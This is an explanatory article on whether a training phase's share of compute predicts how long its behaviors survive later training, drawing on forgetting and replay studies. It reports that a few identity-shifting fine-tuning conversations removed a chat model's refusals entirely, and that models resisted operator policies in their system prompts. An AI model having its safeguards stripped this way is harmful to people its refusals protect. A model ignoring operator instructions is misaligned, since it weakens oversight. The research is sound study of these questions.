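# Does the compute share of a training phase predict how durable its behaviors are?

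## What are the compute share of a training phase and the durability of a behavior?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Developers train it in phases. The first phase usually takes most of the computation, and the later, smaller phases turn the network into an assistant that answers questions, follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. Each phase starts from the network the previous one produced, so later training can keep, weaken or erase what the network learned earlier.

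The compute share of a phase is the fraction of all training operations that the phase uses. The durability of a behavior is how much of it remains after a stated amount and kind of later training. Whether compute share predicts durability matters to anyone who wants to preserve a trait, such as the refusal of harmful requests, or to remove one.

### The phases of training

A network's behavior depends on its parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the training software runs a batch of tokens through the network and computes the loss, a number that is high when the network gave low probability to the text that followed. It then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called an update, and the learning rate sets its size.

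In pretraining, the first phase, the model learns to predict the next token across hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens of general text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model can continue a document but does not consistently answer a user. Midtraining continues next-token prediction for a shorter time, on text that developers have selected for quality or to teach a particular skill, such as mathematics or handling long documents.

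Post-training is all the later training that turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model trains on example prompts and responses. Preference optimization often follows. The most common form in open models is direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, a program or a second model scores them, and the updates make high-scoring responses more likely.

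Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, went through these phases in this order. For the 32-billion-parameter version, *Olmo 3* (2025) reports about 47 days for pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer documents, then about 9 days for post-training.

### Compute share and its arithmetic

Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Running a token forward through the network costs roughly two, a multiplication and an addition for each weight. The backward pass, which computes how each weight should change, costs roughly four more. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) include the same rule as one way to estimate training compute:

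C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides a worked example. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters to study how text about AI systems affects later behavior. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens, midtraining 50 billion and SFT about 4 billion. Pretraining therefore took 6 × 6.9 billion × 500 billion operations, or about 2.07 × 10²². The last two columns below come from dividing each phase's tokens by its batch size, which was 4.19 million tokens in the first two phases and 1.05 million in SFT.

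| Phase | Tokens | Operations | Compute share | Updates | Share of updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion | 2.07 × 10²² | 90% | 119,000 | 88% |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | 2.07 × 10²¹ | 9% | 11,900 | 9% |
| SFT | 4 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.7% | 3,800 | 2.8% |

The table leaves out a DPO phase that ran for five hours on six processors, a tiny fraction of the total compute. The model has the same number of parameters throughout, so 6 and P cancel when a phase's compute is divided by the total, and the phase's compute share equals its share of the tokens. Its share of the updates can differ because batch sizes vary. SFT used smaller batches, so its share of the updates was four times its compute share.

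Token counts are a poor guide to compute in reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate every response before it can train on it. Morrison, Smith and Strubell measured processor time for each phase of Olmo 3 in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026). In the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, SFT took about 18,000 GPU-hours over two runs of some 22 billion tokens each. Reinforcement learning processed fewer tokens than SFT in its training step, 18.7 billion, but took about 96,000 GPU-hours, which was about 8% of the total and second only to pretraining. GPU-hours are an imperfect measure of operations, since the processors doing the updates sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for responses. Reinforcement learning's share can be larger when developers start from an existing model. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), the main reinforcement learning stage took 1,697 GPU-hours,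 compared with 327 for continued pretraining, SFT and preference optimization combined.

The total also depends on which operations are counted. For the largest models, the European Commission includes operations used to generate non-public synthetic training data, even if the developer later discards the data. For smaller models, it counts only operations that contribute directly to changing the weights. The difference can be large. Morrison and colleagues estimate that generating synthetic data for Olmo 3's post-training emitted 675 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, slightly more than the 647 tonnes from all the final training runs together. The narrower count is more natural for a question about what lasts in the weights, though in reinforcement learning it is hard to separate generating the data from training on it.

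A behavior's data share is the fraction of all training tokens, across all phases, that are in examples of the behavior. Compute share instead describes a whole phase, and most of that phase's compute may have nothing to do with the behavior. Pretraining text may also contain examples of it. In the worked example, about 150,000 of the 2.15 million SFT conversations concerned safety. If those conversations were of average length, they made up around 7% of a phase that was 0.7% of training, or roughly one training token in 2,000.

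A fourth way to rank phases is by distance in weight space, which is how far the weights end up from where they were when the phase began. This distance depends partly on the learning rate and on how closely successive updates agree in direction. A short phase with a consistent signal can move a model further than a long phase whose updates mostly cancel out. For example, 400 equal steps in a single direction end 400 step-lengths from the start, while 10,000 steps of the same size in random directions end only about 100 step-lengths away.

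Regulators already use compute as a rough proxy for how much a model has changed. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies an existing general-purpose model takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. The SFT phase in the worked example would use less than one-fortieth of that threshold, even though SFT teaches a text predictor to answer as an assistant.

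### Durability as a measurement

Durability can only be measured relative to specific later training, so a claim that a behavior is durable needs to state the behavior, the later training, and the score before and after that training. "Refusal is fragile" is incomplete because it names only the behavior.

One way to keep score is with the loss. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, pretrain a model, post-train it on a target dataset, and then fine-tune it on something else. They measure the loss on held-out target data twice:

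Immediate loss = loss on the target data just after post-training

Retained loss = loss on the same target data after the later fine-tuning

A lower retained loss means that more of the capability survived, and the gap between the two numbers is the amount forgotten. Feng and colleagues also track the loss on the new task. This check is necessary because fine-tuning with a tiny learning rate would preserve the old capability but teach almost nothing. A fair comparison measures how much of the old skill each model kept at the same level of success on the new task.

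For a behavior that a model either shows or does not show, a rate is easier to read. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, count the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses and define erosion as a drop in that share:

Erosion = refusal rate before the later phase − refusal rate after it

Lu and colleagues define protection as a baseline model's erosion minus another model's erosion under the same training, so a positive value means the other model lost less. They count a response as a refusal if one of ten stock phrases, such as "I cannot", appears in its first 300 characters. Because this method detects the wording of a refusal, a change in how a model phrases its refusals could be mistaken for erosion. They checked the results against a separate classifier, which agreed on 97 to 99% of responses.

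Erosion does not take into account how much of the behavior the earlier phase installed in the first place. For that one needs a third score, from before the behavior's own training:

Fraction lost = (score after installing − score after later training) ÷ (score after installing − score before installing)

A value of 0 means the whole installed change survived, and 1 means the behavior returned to its original level. Values above 1 are possible if later training pushes the behavior below that level. The fraction becomes unreliable when the installed change is small, because dividing by a small number magnifies noise in the scores.

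In this hypothetical example, two models each refuse 90 of 100 harmful prompts after SFT and then go through the same later training.

| | Before SFT | After SFT | After later training | Erosion | Fraction lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 90 | 80 | 10 points | 50% |
| Model B | 10 | 90 | 50 | 40 points | 50% |

A test run only after SFT would show no difference between the models, but after the later training, model A refuses 30 more prompts than model B. The later training removed half of what SFT had added in both models, and model A ends higher because much of its refusal was there before SFT began. The endpoint or the erosion is the relevant measure for how safe the final model is, while the fraction of SFT's gain that was lost is the relevant measure for how well SFT sticks. Published results often support only one of these readings.

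### Three tests that share a name

Researchers use words such as "persistence" and "resistance" for at least three tests, and a behavior can pass one and fail another.

The mildest test is later training that is benign and unrelated to the behavior. Tice and colleagues, for instance, trained their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. Losing the behavior under such training is called wash-out. Training is not always clearly unrelated to the behavior. General preference data contains no instruction to stop refusing, but it may still teach a model to refuse less if human or machine raters favored compliant answers to borderline requests.

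A harsher test trains the model toward the opposite behavior, for example by fine-tuning a safe model on unsafe answers. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) includes a test of this kind that saves snapshots of a model during SFT and compares how easily training moves it forward to a later snapshot's behavior or back toward an earlier one's. The useful result is how much opposing training it takes to undo the behavior, measured for instance in number of examples. A few hundred examples chosen to reverse a trait could remove it even if it had survived training on a billion tokens of Python code.

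The remaining test involves no training. Someone adds an instruction that conflicts with the model's habits to the prompt and checks whether the output changes. *Alignment Inertia* (Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei, 2026) mainly measures this, although it presents the result as an audit of how durable the influence of training data is. The researchers asked two open models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, to act as content moderators and mark each item REMOVE or ALLOW. Each model judged 500 health claims and 500 social media posts without a policy. The researchers then added a more permissive or more restrictive policy to the system prompt, the standing instruction an operator gives a model. The Override Success Rate is the share of conflicting cases in which the decision changed, and alignment inertia is the remainder.

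The success rate ranged from 80.0% for Mistral under the permissive health policy to 10.2% for Llama under the restrictive one. Barreto and colleagues interpret the low figure as strong resistance to removing content that the model first found acceptable. This is hard to accept as it stands, because under the restrictive policy they count every item the model originally allowed as a conflict, including true health claims, which the policy permits. A model that continues to allow a true claim has followed the instruction but is still scored as inert. Among claims that the policy did require Llama to remove, the success rate was still only 17.2% for false claims and 16.1% for partly false ones. That looks more like real resistance, but a model that misclassified those claims as established medicine would give the same answers. Mistral changed its decision on 82.9% of the false claims and 63.6%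 of the partly false ones.

Barreto and colleagues also fine-tuned both models on up to 1,500 examples labeled according to the new policy, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. This does count as training aimed at reversal. The success rate rose in two of eight conditions and fell in six, by as much as 46.5 points. The same definition problem probably explains some of the fall. In the restrictive hate-speech condition, harmless posts were labeled ALLOW, so a model that learned its training labels perfectly would count as inert on all of them. After fine-tuning, Llama's success rate was 5.1% on harmless posts, against 75.0% on hateful and 79.2% on offensive ones, which is roughly what we would expect if it had learned the labels. Two of the medical conditions for Mistral and one for Llama also had only a little more than 500 training examples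 each.

Even with a cleaner definition, the study could not connect inertia to a phase of training. Barreto and colleagues do not treat inertia alone as evidence of which data produced a behavior, and they leave to future work the base-model experiments that would separate the effects of pretraining from those of instruction tuning. A system prompt does not change a model's weights, so ignoring one is not evidence of how the model's behavior would hold up under further training.

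### Three accounts of what lasts

On the primacy account, what a model learns first lasts longest. The usual reasoning is that early training forms the internal features that later phases build on, so later phases change those features little. On the recency account, the most recent training governs behavior, and each new phase weakens the effects of earlier ones. On the volume account, the behaviors trained on the most data last longest, regardless of when that data came. We would expect a strong link between compute share and durability if the volume account were true and each behavior's data were spread across the phases in proportion to their size.

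The primacy, recency and volume accounts make different predictions when the amount of data stays fixed and only its position changes. Suppose developers insert one billion tokens that teach a single behavior at the start, middle or end of a 100-billion-token pretraining run, then put all three models through identical post-training and identical unrelated fine-tuning. The behavior should be strongest in the model given the data at the start if primacy is right, or at the end if recency is right. The volume account predicts no difference. Researchers would need to score the behavior both before and after fine-tuning, because the model given the data at the end may start fine-tuning with a higher score and then decline at the same rate as the others.

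Ordinary training pipelines can't separate the effect of a phase's size from the effect of its order, because pretraining is both the largest phase and the first. If its effects outlast those of post-training, size and order explain the result equally well. The literature also conflates the two. Tice and colleagues note that pretraining accounts for most of the compute and data, and in the same sentence infer that "early-acquired tendencies may be difficult to overwrite", which is a claim about order. Pretraining also has a third advantage, because later phases keep exercising much of what it taught. Every SFT example written in English is also practice in English, whereas a narrow behavior such as refusal may get no practice.

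Separating the accounts takes experiments that depart from the usual recipe. Feng and colleagues fix the total amount of target data and vary how it is split between pretraining and post-training. Lu and colleagues train models on the same two bodies of text in opposite orders, so the models differ in which text came last but not in how much of each they were trained on. Neither design changes position alone, because data moved earlier usually meets a different learning rate and is followed by more training that could weaken its effect.

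## Why does later training erase earlier training, and how fast?

All phases of training change the same weights, and each update depends only on the current batch of text. When that batch contains no example of an older behavior, the loss does not penalize changes that damage that behavior. In *Catastrophic Interference in Connectionist Networks* (1989), Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described a small network that had learned sums with the number 1 but lost them as it learned sums with the number 2. Researchers now call such a sharp loss catastrophic forgetting.

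### Interference in shared weights

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. It takes two inputs and computes

output = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

Suppose the model has weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1 and has learned one old example, with inputs (1, 1) and a target of 2. It then trains on one new example, with inputs (1, 0) and a target of −1. The error is the output minus the target, and each step subtracts learning rate × error × input from each weight. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step lowers w₁ by 0.5 × 2 × 1 = 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is 0.

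| Step | w₁ | w₂ | Output on new example (target −1) | Output on old example (target 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.75 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.25 |
| Limit | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

By the time the model has learned the new answer, its old answer has gone from 2 to 0. At each step,

change in old output = −(learning rate) × (error on new example) × (overlap)

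The overlap is the sum of the products of matching inputs, here 1 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1. If the new inputs were (1, −1), the overlap would be 0, and the model could learn any target for them without changing the old answer. The same formula holds approximately for a small step in a language model, but there the overlap is between the two examples' gradients, the directions in which each example pushes the weights.

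The amount of training on the old example makes no difference here, because training on the new one changes weights of (1, 1) at the same speed whether they took ten steps to reach or ten million. The model could also fit both examples, since w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3 would give 2 on the old example and −1 on the new one. Training on the new example alone never reaches those weights, because only the old example pushes w₂ upward. Mixing the old example back in would be replay, which means using data from one phase in the training of a later one.

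### How fast facts fade during pretraining

Forgetting also happens during pretraining. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured it in OLMo, the first generation of the Olmo family. They took 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models from partway through pretraining and resumed training on the original data, with 120 invented passages added to the batches, including one about a government of Mars. The passages appeared either once, ten times word for word, or ten times in different wordings, with 100 training steps between appearances.

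The researchers tracked the log-probability that the model assigned to a phrase completing a fact from the passage. It rose each time the passage appeared and then fell. They measured the share of the gain that the model retained, which is 1 minus the "fraction lost" from the previous section. They used the peak after the last appearance as the score after installing.

The retained share fell in a nearly straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of steps since the peak:

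drop in retained share from step t₁ to step t₂ ≈ a × log(t₂ ÷ t₁)

A model therefore loses as much between steps 100 and 1,000 as between steps 10 and 100. (Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but the curve they fit is logarithmic.) A larger value of a means faster forgetting. In the 7-billion-parameter model, after 500 billion tokens of pretraining, a was 0.25 for the exact wording of passages repeated verbatim and 0.21 when the wording varied. With 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048, it took dozens of times fewer later tokens to erase the gain.

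More pretraining did not by itself make the model retain new facts better. For verbatim passages, a (lower means slower forgetting) was 0.26 after 170 billion tokens, 0.25 after 500 billion and 0.20 after 1.5 trillion. The learning rate had also fallen by 1.5 trillion tokens, and when Chang and colleagues gave all three copies of the model the same constant learning rate, the 1.5-trillion-token copy lost its advantage.

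They suggest that a fact survives pretraining if it comes up again before the previous gain has worn off. If it recurs at longer intervals, the gains would never accumulate, however long pretraining lasted. This is a hypothesis, and the experiment measured probabilities rather than the model's answers. If it is right, it changes the volume account somewhat, because total exposure would matter less than how often the fact recurs. Once pretraining ends, the fact stops recurring unless later data also contain it.

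### A scaling law for forgetting in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning also changes the kind of text the model trains on, and the resulting loss of earlier abilities can be large. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), SFT on particular skills lowered scores for general capabilities by an average of 33.2 percentage points. On questions that combined mathematics with format instructions, SFT raised mathematical correctness from 40.6% to 65.0%, but the model no longer followed the format instructions.

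Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, looked for a formula that predicts the damage. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, on general web text. They then fine-tuned each one on 12 kinds of text, with between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each kind and with varying amounts of replay, about 1,500 runs in all. Their measure of forgetting was the rise in loss on the pretraining text at the point where the model did best on held-out fine-tuning text. This formula predicted the loss to within about 0.5% on average:

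Loss after = loss before + A × Dᵝ ÷ ((1 + B × p) × N)ᵅ + E

D is the number of distinct fine-tuning tokens, N is the number of parameters, and p is the fraction of the fine-tuning mix that comes from pretraining text. The other five letters are constants that Bethune and colleagues fitted separately for each kind of text. For scientific papers from arXiv, β is 0.30 and α is 0.74, so ten times as much fine-tuning text doubles the middle term, and a model ten times larger divides it by about 5.5.

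Putting the fitted constants into the formula for a model with 109 million parameters and 9 million tokens of fine-tuning text gives roughly these rises in pretraining loss:

| Fine-tuning text | No replay | 1% replay |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics exercises | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| arXiv papers | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| English Wikipedia | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The mathematics exercises resemble web text least and do the most damage, and replay helps most with them. With 1% replay, most of the remaining damage is the constant E, which is 0.05 or 0.06 for every kind of text. It would remain even if the model trained only on pretraining text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, which was very low at the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning at a higher rate undid part of the benefit of that low rate.

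The protection in the formula more likely comes from model size than from the volume of pretraining. Models with more pretraining did forget less, but every model in the study received 100 pretraining tokens per parameter, so a model with ten times the parameters also had ten times the data and a hundred times the compute. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, varied size and data separately in small models that first learned English and then Spanish. Larger models forgot less than smaller ones that had reached the same pretraining loss, but at a fixed size of 6 million parameters, longer pretraining led to more forgetting. Their explanation is that a small model trained for very long has no spare capacity, so new learning has to overwrite something.

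### What replay and the learning rate change

Replay needs little old text. In one of the runs by Bethune and colleagues with 1% replay, the model had replayed only about 600,000 tokens of pretraining text when it reached its best fine-tuning score. Even the smallest model in the study had trained on 5.1 billion tokens in pretraining, more than 8,000 times as many. Keeping an old capability therefore depends far less on how much data first built it than on whether later training still includes some of that data. Likewise, in the two-weight model, one old example in the mix is enough to pull w₂ to the right value.

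Models can generate their own replay data instead of reusing the original text. Marek and colleagues trained a model of 2 million parameters on four tasks in turn (addition, reversing digits, sorting digits and addition modulo 1,000), and accuracy on each earlier task collapsed. When a frozen copy of the model generated replay examples of the earlier tasks before each new one, the forgetting disappeared.

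They tried the same idea on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model produced text resembling its pretraining data. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on this text removed nearly all the forgetting on three science and general knowledge tests. Ordinary next-token training on the public Olmo 3 pretraining data, used as a substitute for Llama's own, made the forgetting worse, possibly because the model had to learn another new distribution.

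A lower learning rate also reduces forgetting, but it takes more steps. Marek and colleagues trained small models to a set loss on English, then to the same loss on Spanish. The models that learned Spanish at a lower rate had lost less English by that point. The two-weight model does not predict this, because in it a smaller learning rate leads to the same weights, only more slowly. In a real network the gradients change as the weights move, so large and small steps can lead to different weights. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found the same for SFT, where large and small steps produced qualitatively different models at an equal SFT loss. At low enough rates, however, halving the rate doubles the number of steps without reducing forgetting further.

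Developers face this trade-off most directly in continual pretraining, when they resume next-token training on a large new body of text. Pretraining usually ends at a small fraction of its highest learning rate, and a model that continues at that rate adapts slowly. Raising the rate speeds up adaptation but causes forgetting. In *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) raised the rate, lowered it again over the new data, and added replay. They pretrained 405-million-parameter models on the Pile, a mostly English collection, then continued training on either a second English collection or German text.

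With 5% replay for the English data and 25% for the German, the models performed about as well on average as models trained from scratch on the old and new data together, and used much less compute. The result on the English data also held for a 10-billion-parameter model. These replay fractions are much larger than 1%, but continual pretraining uses hundreds of billions of new tokens, thousands of times more than the fine-tuning runs of Bethune and colleagues.

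Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can improve performance on the new task, even though it takes up room in the training mix. They trained 150-million-parameter models on about 4 billion tokens of web text and 4 million tokens of a target skill, keeping the total number of steps fixed. Without replay, a model would have needed 1.87 times as much target-skill data to reach the same loss on instruction following, 1.49 times as much on mathematics, and 1.09 times as much on code. In 8-billion-parameter Llama models, replay improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and Basque question answering by up to 2%.

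Kotha and Liang suggest that replay may help by reducing an instability in the first steps of fine-tuning and by keeping the model from overfitting a small dataset. Replay mattered less when pretraining had already included target data. In their code experiments, it stopped helping once three-quarters of the target data had been moved into the earlier phase. These experiments measured how well a model learned the new skill but did not test how long the skill lasted.

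### Optimizer memory length

Weight decay weakens old training whatever the new text contains. It is part of AdamW, the most common optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into updates). At each step AdamW shrinks every weight slightly and then adds the new update:

wₜ = (1 − ηλ) × wₜ₋₁ − η × uₜ

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the weight decay setting and uₜ is the gradient after averaging over recent steps and rescaling. Every later step multiplies an earlier update's contribution by (1 − ηλ), so after k steps a fraction (1 − ηλ)ᵏ is left, or about e^(−kηλ). Wang and Aitchison (2024), in *How to set AdamW's weight decay*, pointed out that the weights are therefore a moving average of past updates, with a memory length of

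1 ÷ (ηλ) steps

With a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴ and a weight decay of 0.1, the memory length is about 33,000 steps. After that many steps, 37% of an update's direct contribution remains, and after 100,000 steps, 5% remains. The pretraining run in the previous section's example took 119,000 steps. If these settings stayed constant throughout that run, about 3% of the first update's direct contribution would remain at the end.

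Memory is often shorter still relative to the length of pretraining. In *Power Lines*, Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025) searched for the weight decay that gave the lowest loss and expressed the resulting memory length as a share of the run. At one training token per parameter, the best memory length was about the entire run. At 1,000 tokens per parameter, it was about 1% of the run, measured at the highest learning rate, though their fitted exponent of about −0.52 implies a figure nearer 3%. The learning rate usually falls toward the end of a run, which lengthens the memory of the last updates.

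A phase can thus take most of the compute while most of its updates contribute almost nothing directly to the final weights. They can still have an indirect effect, because early updates determine the weights that later ones start from. The moving-average picture leaves out this effect, as Bergsma and colleagues acknowledge. The model also retains common lessons such as English grammar, because the last updates repeat them.

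Early updates lose their effect faster than decay alone can explain. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training batches in the original order. Although the data mixture had stayed the same throughout training, the models did better on batches from some points than from others, and they did about as well on early batches as on text they had never seen. Memory length largely determined how performance varied across batches, but the early batches had lost more influence than decay could account for, probably because an update computed for one set of weights helps less once the weights have changed.

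Weight decay erases little during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning is short and its learning rate is low. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a weight decay of 0.1, decay shrinks the old weights by 0.1% (1,000 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.1 = 0.001). Many fine-tuning runs use no weight decay, including those of Bethune and colleagues, so none of the forgetting in their scaling law came from decay. The new updates move the weights further than decay does. AdamW rescales gradients so that one step changes a weight by roughly the learning rate. A thousand steps could move a weight by about 0.0003 to 0.01, depending on how consistently they push it in the same direction.

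A behavior can nevertheless flip completely. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment that fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten conversations designed to shift the model's identity. After ten passes through them, the model's safety score on a standard set of harmful requests had fallen from 100% to 0%. That took at most 100 updates, which would shrink the old weights by only 0.3% even at the pretraining settings above. Almost all of the original safety training's contribution to the weights was still there, but a small addition had changed the output.

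### Erased or hidden

This raises the possibility that training often hides an old behavior without erasing it. Hermann Ebbinghaus developed a test for the difference in the 1880s, in his studies of human memory. He relearned material he could no longer recite and measured how much effort he saved:

Savings = (effort to learn at first − effort to relearn) ÷ effort to learn at first

High savings in a network suggest that the old weights still hold much of the behavior. The test needs a control, because a pretrained model picks up many behaviors from a few examples. The control should be a second model that never had the behavior, trained on the same examples.

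Forgetting that brief retraining can reverse is now called spurious forgetting, after the 2025 paper. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found cases of forgetting that partly reversed without any retraining on old data. They taught a small model facts about invented people, such as their hometowns and employers. The answers for one group of people, A, came from one half of the list of possible answers, and those for another group, B, came from the other half. The researchers then trained the model only on new people, whose answers all came from B's half. Recall of facts about A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as it learned them, and then slowly declined. When the new answers came from both halves, recall of facts about A and B declined slowly from the start.

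The collapse is interference of the kind in the two-weight model. Questions about different people share much of their wording, so their internal representations have a part in common. In the simplified model that Palit and colleagues analyze, early fine-tuning moves the representation of every old fact by about the same amount:

rate of shift ≈ −(shared fraction) × (average error on the new facts)

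Because all the new answers lie in one half of the list, their errors push the model in the same direction, and the shift favors that half for every question. The correct answers about A then rank below answers from the wrong half, but their order relative to each other barely changes. The facts about A later recover because a normalization layer rescales each representation to a fixed length. Within that length, a large common shift leaves less room for the part that identifies each person, which the model needs to get the new facts right, so continued training reverses the shift. Meanwhile, changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

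When the researchers subtracted the common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on real facts it could already recall. Its recall of these facts fell and then recovered after fine-tuning on invented people with randomly assigned answers, but it never recovered after fine-tuning on real products and their manufacturers. A product's name partly indicates what kind of company makes it, so the common shift stayed useful and training did not reverse it. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

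This result comes from one pretrained model and concerns facts, so it is uncertain how far it extends to behaviors such as refusal. It does mean that a score taken at a single moment can be misleading. An old behavior that scores zero may be nearly intact, and a behavior that fine-tuning seems to have removed may come back after more training on something else. The collapse in the small model was also deeper at higher learning rates, so some of the damage from high learning rates may be reversible.

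### Where the recency account holds

The fall from 100% to 0% after ten conversations fits the recency account well, as does the finding that a larger quantity of earlier training doesn't protect it. Sun and Dredze (2024) examined the effect of quantity in *Amuro & Char* by fine-tuning copies of OLMo-1B saved at intervals throughout pretraining, each on 6,000 examples of one task. Copies tuned on classification, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same, scored on average 61.4% lower on writing tasks, such as summarizing, than they had before tuning. Copies tuned on writing tasks changed by only 0.3% on classification, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. This pattern held at every stage of pretraining, whereas under the volume account the later copies should have lost less.

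The lopsided result needs careful interpretation because the untuned copies performed at chance on classification, so they had no classification skill to lose. The drop in writing scores may also largely reflect ability that is hidden rather than lost, since a model trained to reply with a one-word label could still be able to summarize. But neither problem explains why more pretraining failed to prevent the drop.

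Recency is a poor guide to which behavior lasts when the new training still gives the old behavior some support. Whether the two phases conflict at all depends on their overlap, and replaying pretraining data as 1% of the new text can prevent most of the damage to pretraining loss. The learning rate also matters, so the last data are not always the most influential. In their study of re-evaluation curves, Bergsma and colleagues inserted 5 billion tokens of code-rich text at one of ten positions in a 50-billion-token pretraining run. In one set of runs, the learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, and the model that ended up best at predicting code was trained on the code-rich text before the drop.

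## Does a larger body of training data pull a model back toward it?

If more training data makes behaviors more durable, those learned in pretraining should outlast those learned later, because no later phase uses nearly as much data. *Language Models Resist Alignment*, which won a Best Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, makes the strongest case for this view. It argues that fine-tuned models tend to return to the behavior they had after pretraining, and that this tendency, which it calls elasticity, grows with the amount of pretraining data. It supports this claim with a theorem and experiments on models of up to 72 billion parameters.

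### Compression and the theorem

The theorem measures how well a model fits a dataset by how much the model could compress it. A model that predicts text well can encode it in few bits, because an efficient code gives short codewords to likely tokens. A token with predicted probability p takes −log₂(p) bits, so a token with probability 1/2 takes 1 bit and one with probability 1/16 takes 4. The compression rate is the compressed length divided by the original length. It rises and falls with the loss, so a lower rate means a better fit.

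There are three datasets in the theorem: the pretraining text D₁, a much smaller alignment dataset D₂, and a still smaller set of later fine-tuning data D₃. The theorem assumes that the model learns how often each string of tokens occurs in all three combined:

learned probability = (|D₁| × p₁ + |D₂| × p₂ + |D₃| × p₃) ÷ (|D₁| + |D₂| + |D₃|)

Here |D₁| is the size of the pretraining data and p₁ is the frequency of the string in it, and likewise for the others. Let k be |D₁| ÷ |D₂|. As D₃ grows from nothing, the fit to the other two datasets changes, and the theorem compares the speeds:

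speed of change for D₂ ≈ constant × k × speed of change for D₁

With 1 trillion pretraining tokens and 1 billion alignment tokens, k is 1,000. If the constant were 1, later fine-tuning that raised the loss on pretraining text by 0.0001 would raise the loss on the alignment data by 0.1. For a model of fixed size, k is also the ratio of the two phases' compute, so compute share would predict durability almost directly if the theorem described real training.

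*Language Models Resist Alignment* illustrates the result with two springs joined end to end. A pull on the pair passes through both springs with the same force, and each stretches by the force divided by its stiffness. If one spring is 1,000 times stiffer, it stretches by a millimeter when the other stretches by a meter. Dataset size plays the part of stiffness, and the stretch is the change in the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions are from the dataset's distribution:

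dataset size × change in divergence = the same value for every dataset

Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a model's weights stay where they are when training ends. Further training moves them only in response to the new data, so any pull from pretraining has to come from the state in which pretraining left the weights.

### What the theorem leaves open

The appendix gives the constant as 1/α², where α describes how evenly probability is spread over strings. A few strings are common and most are rare, but a higher α means a more even spread. With k at 1,000, the alignment fit would change 10 times as fast as the pretraining fit if α were 10, and at nearly the same speed if α were 30. The proof assumes that α is "sufficiently large", and the paper does not estimate it for real text. The theorem therefore shows how the ratio of speeds grows with k, but does not give the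 ratio for any particular model.

The direction of the change is also unclear. The theorem uses a normalized rate, defined as a constant minus the compression rate. By that definition, the normalized rate rises when the fit improves, but the paper describes an increase as a worse fit.

The result also depends on how the datasets overlap. If they share no strings, adding D₃ lowers the learned probability of every string in D₁ and D₂ by the same proportion, so the loss rises equally on both, whatever k is. The proof excludes this case by assuming that every string has some probability in every dataset and that the datasets are statistically independent. But unsafe fine-tuning data are not independent of safety data, since the two contain opposite answers to similar requests.

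The theorem differs most from practice in assuming that one model is fitted to all the data together. Suppose that 10% of replies to harmful requests in the pretraining text are refusals, compared with 90% in the alignment data. With k at 1,000, the formula for learned probability gives a refusal rate of (1,000 × 0.1 + 0.9) ÷ 1,001, or about 10.1%, so alignment would have almost no effect even before any later fine-tuning. Real models refuse far more often after safety training because they train on the alignment data last, without the pretraining data mixed in.

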